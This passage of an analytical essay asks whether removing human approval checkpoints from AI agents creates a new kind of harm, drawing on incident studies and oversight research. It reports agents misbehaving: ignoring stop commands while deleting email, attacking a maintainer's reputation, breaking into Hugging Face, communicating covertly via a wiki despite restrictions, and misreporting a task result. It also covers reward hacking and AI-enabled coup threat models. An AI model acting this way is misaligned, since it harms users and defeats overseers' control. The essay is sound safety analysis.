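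The formula also counts each harm once, however long it lasts. Harm can last longer when nobody knew about the action, because someone first has to find out what happened, and the agent's own report may be wrong. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering pizza believed the agent's report that it had put three items in the cart, but there were only two.

A higher catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that a person is responsible for what the agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that agents on many platforms pause before a consequential action and resume only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. A reviewer model could stop more harmful actions than that person, but then no person would have made the decision. Even when a person does decide, Dissanayake and colleagues argue that final approval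 alone does not make a user meaningfully responsible, because she may accept code that she could not have judged. One of their participants understood what the code should produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests.

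## Does removing the checkpoint create a new kind of harm?

A count of harmful actions leaves open whether they are the same sort of harm as before. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes the loss of human control as a source of risks "unique to AI systems that can act in the world on their own". Someone who has had to restore a database after an ordinary mistake may wonder what is unique about an agent deleting one. People who disagree about this are often talking about different things, because "the nature of the harm" can mean:

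- *the loss*, or what the victim suffers
- *the route*, or how the harm comes about
- *the decision*, or who chose the harmful act, if anyone did

### One database, deleted twice

Suppose two companies use the same coding agent on identical systems, and at both the agent deletes the live database, as happened at PocketOS. At the first company, the agent had to ask for approval, and a developer clicked "yes". The second company had switched on auto-approve, so the deletion ran immediately.

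The developer at the first company may have read the prompt and wrongly thought it was about a test database, or she may have clicked without reading it. These are separate cases in the table.

| | Approved after reading | Approved without reading | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | The database | The database | The database |
| The route | The agent proposes, a person judges, the deletion runs | The agent proposes, a person clicks, the deletion runs | The agent acts and the deletion runs |
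| The decision | A person chose this deletion, by mistake | No person chose this deletion | No person chose this deletion |

A customer whose booking has vanished can't tell from the loss alone which company she was dealing with. She might feel more wronged if somebody had deleted it on purpose, but nobody did in any of the three cases. She may care a lot about whom to complain to, but that concerns the decision and doesn't change what she lost.

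When the developer approved the deletion without reading the request, no person chose the deletion, just as at the company with no prompt. But it still depended on a person, because the request would have waited indefinitely if the developer had gone home. A company that switches off a prompt nobody reads therefore removes the need for a person to act, but it doesn't remove a human decision, because nobody was making one. If people were reading the prompt, switching it off removes both.

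The comparison assumes that the same deletion happens every time, so it can't reveal harms that would never have happened with a person involved, or harms that depend on many people being absent at once.

### The case for a new kind

Someone who thinks the harm is new can grant that the loss is the same and rest the case on the route and the decision. The argument has four premises:

1. A chatbot's words do damage only if a person acts on them, and an agent removes that step.
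2. When an agent acts alone, nobody decides on the particular harmful act.
3. Large harmful projects used to need many people, any of whom could refuse to help or report what was happening. Agents can do those people's work.
4. People who stop doing and checking the work lose the skill, which makes the checkpoint hard to restore.

### Does a person stand between the words and the damage?

Removing the checkpoint increases what Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call "directness of impact", the degree to which a system affects the world without a person in between. They list it as one of four characteristics that make a system more agentic, along with underspecification (people give the system a goal but not a method), goal-directedness and long-term planning. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types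 the queries, opens the papers and decides which ones matter. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and its user may have no chance to choose the papers.

Removing the checkpoint does create a new kind of harm when agents run commands, make payments or delete data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of researchers and policy advisers, treats agents as a heightened risk because their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Yoshua Bengio, one of its chairs, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", while agents can work on a problem for hours or days.

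What an AI writes can also cause harm even if nobody acts on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents involving both chatbots and more autonomous systems. In one, Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. In another, the news app NewsBreak published an AI-written account of a murder that never happened, and the police had to deny it.

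A person standing between an AI system and harm is a safeguard only if they are in a position to tell when the system is wrong. Sometimes that person is the victim and offers no protection. A chatbot persona told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents by type of failure, of which there were 12, and by two bands of autonomy. In the lower band, the user took part in each of the system's contributions. In the higher band, the system worked alone between points where a person delegated, approved or observed. The table shows five of the 12 types.

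| What went wrong | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Access or authority spread beyond its original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Nobody could properly undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| The error went unnoticed until it affected something else | 114 | 38 |
| Users came to depend on the system | 49 | 5 |

The more autonomous systems account for about a third of incidents but nine in ten of those where people had no time to act, as we would expect if the premise is right. However, the counts depend on what journalists and others chose to report, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the differences.

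All 12 types appeared in both bands, and greater autonomy changed the form of a failure more often than its type. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that autonomy creates no new kind of harm, because the researchers started from guidelines for an earlier generation of AI and wrote categories broad enough to cover both bands. They describe the overlap as a property of their classification rather than a finding about agents. For example, "no effective repair" includes both the false claims about the German journalist, which came back three days after Microsoft removed them, and a case in which Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Putting both cases in one category doesn't settle whether they are the same kind of harm.

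### Machines that already act unattended

Removing the checkpoint does not by itself create a new kind of harm, because software has been doing damage without anyone's approval for decades. In 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Computer worms spread from machine to machine on their own. Industrial control systems open valves and shut down pumps faster than an operator could.

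Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI will change society much as earlier technologies did, use two of these precedents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that nuclear reactors need faster reactions than people have, so engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools while people keep overall control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they discuss computer worms, which did billions of dollars of damage. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. People responded with faster patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting security holes, without restricting access to computers.

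One reply is that each of these machines does a narrow job. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product. A trading program can quickly buy the wrong shares, but it can't search the company's files for a password and delete the customer database. A coding agent chooses how to reach its goal, and a terminal and an internet connection give it many ways to do so.

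One incident that Wang and colleagues collected shows how far an agent's methods can stray from its task. A coding agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, submitted code to a software project and had it rejected because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up the volunteer who maintained the project and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Hostile posts are a familiar harm, but the way this one came about is much less familiar, because factory robots and trading programs don't respond to rejected work by attacking someone's reputation.

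This difference in the range of available actions is real, but it is a matter of degree. A driverless car also chooses its own means to a goal and can't consult anyone before it swerves, but it can only steer, brake and accelerate. How unfamiliar an agent's route to harm is therefore depends at least as much on what the agent can access as on whether it needs human approval.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), which documents ten serious vulnerabilities found in a two-week experiment with agents, gives another reason to think older precedents mislead. Internet users gradually learned habits that protected them from earlier threats, but few people yet understand what it means to delegate authority to an agent that keeps running. That is a good reason to expect more damage over the next few years, but it doesn't justify calling the damage a new kind, since nobody had protective habits when the first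 worms appeared either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the earlier transition was painful.

### A choice that no person made

The deletion is unusual because the agent selected it from among alternatives, in pursuit of a goal, and no person made that selection. When an employee deletes the wrong database, a person has made the choice, even though her employer didn't. A burst pipe that floods the server room also does harm without anyone deciding on it, but it involves no choice at all.

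This can happen without a malfunction. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs, and describe a system trained to get the highest score in a boat-racing game. It left the course and circled indefinitely, collecting points without finishing the race. Its training rewarded this behavior, though its programmers had not chosen it.

The choice to delegate matters a great deal for responsibility, and Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility away from people. But a user who chose to delegate may not have chosen the harmful act, as with the sponsorship in Davos. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a booking service for a user. While testing what it could do, it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. Even if the user was careless, no person decided to remove that customer.

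The sceptic's other objection is that many approvers were not deciding anything either. This is right, as the unread approval in the table shows. The premise is true of many of today's agents, but removing the checkpoint made it true only where somebody was still using the checkpoint to decide.

### People who could refuse

A permission prompt gives one person a chance to say no. Large projects have traditionally needed many people to draft the orders, keep the accounts, move the money and guard the building, and any of them could refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

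Suppose a harmful project needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If agents that always comply take over 45 of the jobs, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. These figures are invented, and real people influence one another's decisions, but the example shows how much protection many people can provide even when each is likely to go along.

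A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. The central worry about AI-enabled coups is that such a leader would need fewer of them if AI systems did their work. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that, without anyone plotting it, institutions could hand over one function after another to AI systems, each for sensible reasons, until people have little say in what the institutions do. Chan and colleagues write that power may concentrate in a "coding elite" (a term they borrow) of developers, executives and investors, or may drift away from people altogether. They add that citizens can govern themselves only if they know why decisions are made. An explanation of one decision may not reveal the plan behind a long series of them, so a single checkpoint could not solve this problem.

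Agents can refuse too, and a well-trained model might refuse more reliably than a frightened clerk. But 45 copies of the same model don't make independent decisions. If they all refuse or all comply together, with the same 5% chance of refusing, the chance that the project meets no resistance falls only from 77% to about 74%. Whoever controls the model may also be able to retrain it. People have replaced other people's cooperation with machines before, and plenty of soldiers and clerks have obeyed terrible orders. Human refusal was therefore never a dependable barrier, but nobody could remove it by changing a setting.

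For today's coding agents, this premise is mostly false. When a developer turns off approval prompts, she is the only person who loses a chance to refuse, and she wanted the task done. The premise would hold only if delegation were far wider, across a ministry or an army, and agents could also do the work that still requires people to be physically present.

Small versions of this already exist, though. Amazon required a second person to approve production changes, which gave that person a chance to refuse them. Wang and colleagues argue that when the company's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, it also inherited the engineer's standing in that process, so the rule no longer guaranteed a second opinion. Amazon blames misconfigured access. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased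 as routine administration. A clerk might have asked who wanted the records, although clerks fall for such requests too.

### Could people take the checkpoint back?

Removing a checkpoint is an ordinary risk if people can restore it whenever they like. Otherwise, removing it also determines how later harms unfold. The premise that people lose skill is meant to show that restoring the checkpoint is hard.

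The evidence that supervising agents erodes skill is still thin, but people do lose the habit of paying attention. Wang and colleagues cite the death of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months. Autopilot was on for 37 of the last trip's 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He still knew how to drive, but he had stopped acting as though he might need to, and he would not have been ready if the car had returned control to him.

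A software team could turn its approval prompts back on in a minute. It would take longer to get back people who know the system well enough to answer them, and by then the team may be producing more code than it can review. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, and predict that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. If so, people might get better at oversight. But a reviewer needs some knowledge of the work itself as well as skill in monitoring the agent.

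The most extreme harm is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents does not meet the report's definition, since investigators were reading the agents' transcripts within weeks, although people now call it a loss-of-control incident.

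Smaller failures to stop an agent are common enough that Wang and colleagues give them their own category, with 42 incidents. In one, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email. She repeatedly commanded it to stop, which was the means of control the product had given her, but it kept going. She had to get to her computer and end the program there, and by then more than 200 messages were gone. For today's agents, then, taking the checkpoint back may be slow and damaging, but it is possible. Again, the claim that it becomes impossible depends on much wider delegation.

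### How much control should people keep?

Mitchell and colleagues go furthest, arguing in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They reviewed research and product marketing and compared the benefits and risks of autonomy for 14 values. More autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but they found that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow. Steps that are safe individually can combine to cause harm, and an agent that writes its own code can create processes that its developers' safeguards don't cover. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and think that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

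They argue that even an AI with very general abilities should remain under some human control, in reply to people who favour full autonomy because it could teach us about human intelligence, compensate for human error, or help solve problems such as hunger.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument is about the amount of risk and doesn't depend on the harm being new. It compares reasons and examples without measuring risk, so it can't establish how steeply the risk rises. "No clear benefit" sounds too strong to anyone who has had an agent finish work overnight. They could answer that an agent working overnight in a sandbox isn't fully autonomous, which they define as writing and running code beyond predefined limits. That answer is fair, but it means the argument rules out fewer agents than the paper's title suggests.

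Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must keep the ability to say "no". Their most striking example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People compared the separate warning systems and found that there was no attack. The example supports the conclusion, but the officers were able to say no because they had other sources of evidence, understood what was at stake, and could take a few minutes to check without the delay triggering a launch. A developer looking at a line of text in her terminal often has none of these advantages.

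Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to stay in control, but they don't think approval is the way to do it. *AI as Normal Technology* describes human review of every action as an extreme form of oversight that removes most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers approve actions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, minimal access, and reversible actions. On their view, removing a permission prompt need not reduce human control.

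The two positions are closer than they sound. Mitchell and colleagues accept partly autonomous agents, and in 2026 they argued that approving an agent's actions wears down the people who do it, which is close to the concern that approval becomes a rubber stamp. The deeper disagreement is about what will keep people in control of AI when nobody requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pressure to come mostly from the market, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and they expect regulation to fill the gaps.

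That works best when the company that deploys an agent also bears the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute past safety failures in mining and meatpacking to companies' ability to push the costs onto others. At PocketOS, much of the loss fell on car rental businesses that had never chosen to use an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that one company's agent might control almost every consumer device and cause catastrophic data loss, though they regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident. Their essay leaves out military AI, where the argument about refusal is strongest.

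Kapoor and Narayanan have largely kept to this view. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. After the summer's incidents, they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), their longest piece on AI safety since the original essay. It covers the Hugging Face break-in, agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and agents that tried to upload malicious software to a public code repository. They present their position as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has mostly seen these events as an alignment crisis.

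### Can a gradual change contain a sharp break?

Autonomy increases in small steps, so it would be surprising if any one of them created a new kind of harm. The most likely candidate is the step from level 5 to level 6 of the 1978 scale, where the system no longer needs a human's approval and instead acts unless a human objects.

How much changes there depends on whether anyone is available to answer. Let *a* be the chance that a person answers a request in time, and *c* the share of harmful requests the person refuses when answering. If unanswered requests are denied, a harmful request runs with probability *a*(1 − *c*). If unanswered requests are approved, the probability rises to *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*). The difference is 1 − *a*, the chance that nobody answers in time. The table uses *c* = 0.5, meaning the person refuses half of the harmful requests they answer.

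| Chance that she answers in time | Harmful request runs if silence means no | Harmful request runs if silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

Letting an agent proceed unless someone objects, instead of making it wait for approval, makes little difference while a person is at the keyboard. It matters a great deal overnight, when nobody is there to object. People make the switch because requiring approval also stops most of the useful requests from running overnight.

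Suppose an agent asks for approval and waits indefinitely for an answer. Now suppose it instead acts if nobody answers within a month, an hour, or two seconds. A month with several reminders is in practice very close to waiting indefinitely, and two seconds is very close to not asking, so the amount of harm changes gradually as the deadline shortens. But adding any deadline, however long, changes the rule abruptly, because some actions then run without anyone's approval. Without a deadline, every action that runs has somebody's "yes", even if it was a careless one.

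Removing the checkpoint sharply changes how decisions are made but does not change the resulting loss. It also changes how that loss comes about, though the practical importance of this depends on how often people are away. Even so, the change is modest, because people were already approving many of those decisions without reading them.

Mitchell and colleagues instead draw the line at full autonomy, because fully autonomous agents might override human control. Their reason suggests that whether people can still change the arrangement afterwards is a more serious test than how an agent interprets silence. Many agents cross the line about silence every night by acting when nobody answers, but a Claude Code user who dislikes this can change the settings the next morning so that the agent waits for her again.
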